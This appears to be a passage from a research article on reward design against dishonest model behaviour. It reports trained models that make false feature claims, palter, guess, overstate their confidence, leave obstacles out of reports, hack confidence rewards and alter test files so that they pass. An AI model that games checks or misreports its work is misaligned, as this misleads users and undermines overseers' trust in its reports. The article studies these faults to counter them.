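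1 − |correlation between the model's beliefs and its claims|

The index measures how little a model's claims depend on its beliefs. It is 1 when the claims have nothing to do with the beliefs, and near 0 when the model claims a feature exactly when it believes the feature is present. It is also near 0 for a model that always claims the opposite of what it believes, because lying also depends on the model's beliefs. Training raised the index by about 0.29.

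After training, Llama-3-8B claimed much more often that the product had the requested feature. When the table listed the feature as absent, the rate of such claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. When the table didn't specify the feature, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The reward in this experiment was user satisfaction before the customer could discover a mistake, so the results are weak evidence about preference data in which raters check facts.

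A verifiable pair could catch the false claims about features, because the table serves as an answer key. It could also catch many unverified claims. If the table doesn't specify a feature, the checker can require the assistant to say so, even though nobody knows whether the product has it. Catching paltering takes a more detailed key that lists the facts a fair answer must include.

Weasel words and empty rhetoric rarely have a correct label. When ten people judged each response, their agreement was 0.03 on weasel words and between 0.11 and 0.18 on the other faults, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge model matched the majority view 90% of the time for unverified claims but only 70% for paltering and empty rhetoric. Pairs based on its labels would therefore be subjective pairs for most of these faults.

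Asking a model to reason before answering is not a reliable remedy either. In Liang and colleagues' tests of several models from 2024 and early 2025, it consistently increased empty rhetoric and paltering.

### Obstacles left out of a report

A model may leave an obstacle it met, such as a missing file, out of its report, and a check against an answer key can easily miss the omission. Suppose a user asks for the sales totals in four files, one of which is missing, and the model reports three correct totals without comment. A checker that compares these totals with the right ones finds no error. But if the developer removed the file on purpose, they can also check whether the report mentions that it is missing. They can then build a preference pair in which a report that mentions the missing file is preferred to one that doesn't.

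Checking claims one by one can encourage omissions. If a checker confirms nine of a response's ten claims but can't confirm the tenth, a caveat, then dropping the caveat raises the share of confirmed claims from 90% to 100%. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* proposes measures to counter this kind of evasion by balancing accuracy with the quality of the response.

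### Guessing instead of "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

An ordinary correctness reward gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, more than saying "I don't know" would.

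If a correct answer earns 1 point and declining to answer earns 0, a developer can discourage guessing by subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence above which the model should answer. With t at 0.5, the penalty is 1 point, and a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points on average. With t at 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right is still worth giving, because it earns 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average, but one with a 70% chance is not.

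*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested the version with a 1-point penalty. The reward was 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The paper compared this with a binary reward that treated abstentions as wrong. The table shows averages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct over four sets of factual questions, with the remaining responses counted as abstentions.

| Retrieved documents | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
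|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| No | Binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| No | Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Yes | None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Yes | Binary reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Yes | Three-way reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Without retrieved documents, the binary reward made the model stop abstaining, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones. The three-way reward led to about two thirds fewer wrong answers than the binary reward, but lowered accuracy by 5.7 points. The model lost roughly one right answer for every eight or nine abstentions, so most abstentions replaced wrong answers.

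The two rewards differ most on questions that the model can't answer. Suppose six of eight responses are wrong and two are "I don't know". Under the binary reward, all eight have the same score, so they give GRPO no training signal. Under the three-way reward, each abstention has an advantage of 1.62, so the update makes abstaining more likely.

A developer can build the same ordering into pairs by marking "I don't know" as preferred to a wrong answer. The developer also needs pairs in which a right answer is preferred to "I don't know", or the model may abstain too often. These pairs should come only from questions that the model gets right often enough, because if it succeeds in one attempt in ten, such a pair rewards a lucky guess.

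Unanswerable problems address only part of this fault. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, "I don't know" earned a point when a maths problem lacked key information. On a solvable problem it earned nothing, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing was still worthwhile when the problem was too hard for the model. Some labels were also wrong. In a sample the researchers checked, only about 87% of the altered problems had been correctly made unanswerable.

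### False confidence

Correctness rewards can make a model overconfident in ways that a test on the training task doesn't show. Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on HotpotQA, then measured the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy on HotpotQA and six other data sets.

| Training | Gap on HotpotQA | Average gap elsewhere | Average accuracy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
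| None | 0.53 | 0.40 | 53.3% |
| Correctness only | 0.37 | 0.46 | 53.9% |
| Correctness and confidence | 0.03 | 0.21 | 56.2% |

Training on correctness alone seemed to improve calibration on HotpotQA, but only because accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. If nearly all of the calibration error was overconfidence, the model's average confidence rose from about 93% to 100%. On the other data sets, accuracy barely changed, so the extra confidence made calibration worse.

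Prompting this model to analyse its uncertainty narrowed the gap elsewhere only from 0.46 to 0.39. Rewarding calibrated confidence reduced it to 0.21, which is still large. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right.

The confidence reward adds a penalty for the squared difference between confidence and outcome. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states its confidence as c, the expected reward is

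p × (1 − (1 − c)²) − (1 − p) × c²

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence c equals the probability p that the answer is correct, where it equals p². A guess with a 10% chance of being correct earns an average of 0.01 if the model states 10% confidence, and −0.63 if it states 90%. Because the honest guess still narrowly beats abstaining, which earns 0, this reward teaches the model to label its guesses rather than to abstain. Users can then decide which answers to rely on.

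A badly designed confidence reward can favor deliberately wrong answers. If the squared penalty is the only reward, an honest answer with a 70% chance of being right scores −0.21 on average. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence scores 0, because its stated confidence is accurate. Adding 1 point for correctness removes this incentive unless the penalty is too large. If the penalty is doubled, an honest answer with a 25% chance of being right scores 0.25 − 0.375 = −0.125 on average, again less than the score for a deliberate error.

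In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking and show that it can happen on practical data sets. They prove that a reward function resists it if reporting honest confidence always gives the highest expected reward, and if this reward never falls as the chance of being right rises.

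They also show that confidence rewards and abstention penalties are closely related. If the model gets the same question under every threshold t and answers whenever its confidence is above t, averaging its scores, with more weight on low thresholds, gives exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues used. A developer who cares most about confident errors can put more weight on high thresholds.

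*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) notes that this reward still gives 0 to both right and wrong answers when they have zero confidence, which may make learning unstable. Its alternative gives every right answer at least 1 point and every wrong answer at most 0.

All these experiments used reinforcement learning. A developer could cover the same fault with preference pairs by taking two responses that give the same answer with different stated confidence, and preferring the one whose confidence is closer to the model's measured success rate on that question. If the model gets a question right in 6 of 10 attempts, the developer should prefer "about 60% sure" to "certain", even when the answer is right.

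### Correct code in the wrong form

A program can pass every test and still be a poor response to the request. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to fix bugs in programs from coding competitions. When the reward depended only on passing the tests, the model learned to rewrite programs from scratch, although it was instructed not to. Human programmers usually change only a few lines, which makes a fix easier to review.

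The researchers' alternative, VARL, trains a second model to distinguish human fixes from generated ones. The reward is

correctness × estimated probability that a human wrote the fix

Under VARL, a fix that passes the tests earns the estimated probability that a human wrote it, such as 0.6, while one that fails earns nothing however human it looks. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as much as the correctness reward did, and kept its edits close in size to human fixes. Rewarding only resemblance to human fixes kept edits small but did not improve accuracy.

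A KL penalty was a weak substitute in the two other tasks where the researchers tried it. In one, the model had to solve arithmetic puzzles but could cheat by changing the test file. With the correctness reward, it cheated more than 96% of the time at every penalty strength tested, compared with 1% under VARL. The penalty on a cheating response may be small because the response can reuse most of the wording of an honest one. However, VARL depends on good examples, and about 90% of the demonstrations in this task were honest.

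The equivalent in preference training is a pair of code fixes that both pass the tests, with the more human-like one marked as preferred. The choice between them is subjective, but it can't teach the model to prefer a failing fix to a working one.

### Pairs and labels for each fault

Detecting most of these faults requires information that an ordinary answer key doesn't contain. The pairs in the table are possible remedies, but few have been used in a mixing experiment.

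| Fault | Pair or label that might cover it | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Bad reasoning with a lucky result | Two right answers, only one with sound steps | Steps that nobody can check |
| Invented support | A response with real quotations over one with invented quotations | Real quotations taken out of context |
| Misleading true statements | A key that lists the facts a fair answer must include | Important facts missing from the key |
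| Omitted caveats and obstacles | Reports on a task with a planted obstacle, only one of which mentions it | Kinds of obstacle that the developer didn't plant |
| False confidence | The same answer with different stated confidence, compared with the model's success rate | Confidence conveyed by tone, and confidence on other topics |
| Guessing | "I don't know" over a wrong answer, balanced by reliable right answers over "I don't know" | Questions whose difficulty for the model has changed since the developer measured it |
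| Vague or empty wording, needless rewriting | A subjective pair in which both responses are correct | Whatever the raters overlook |
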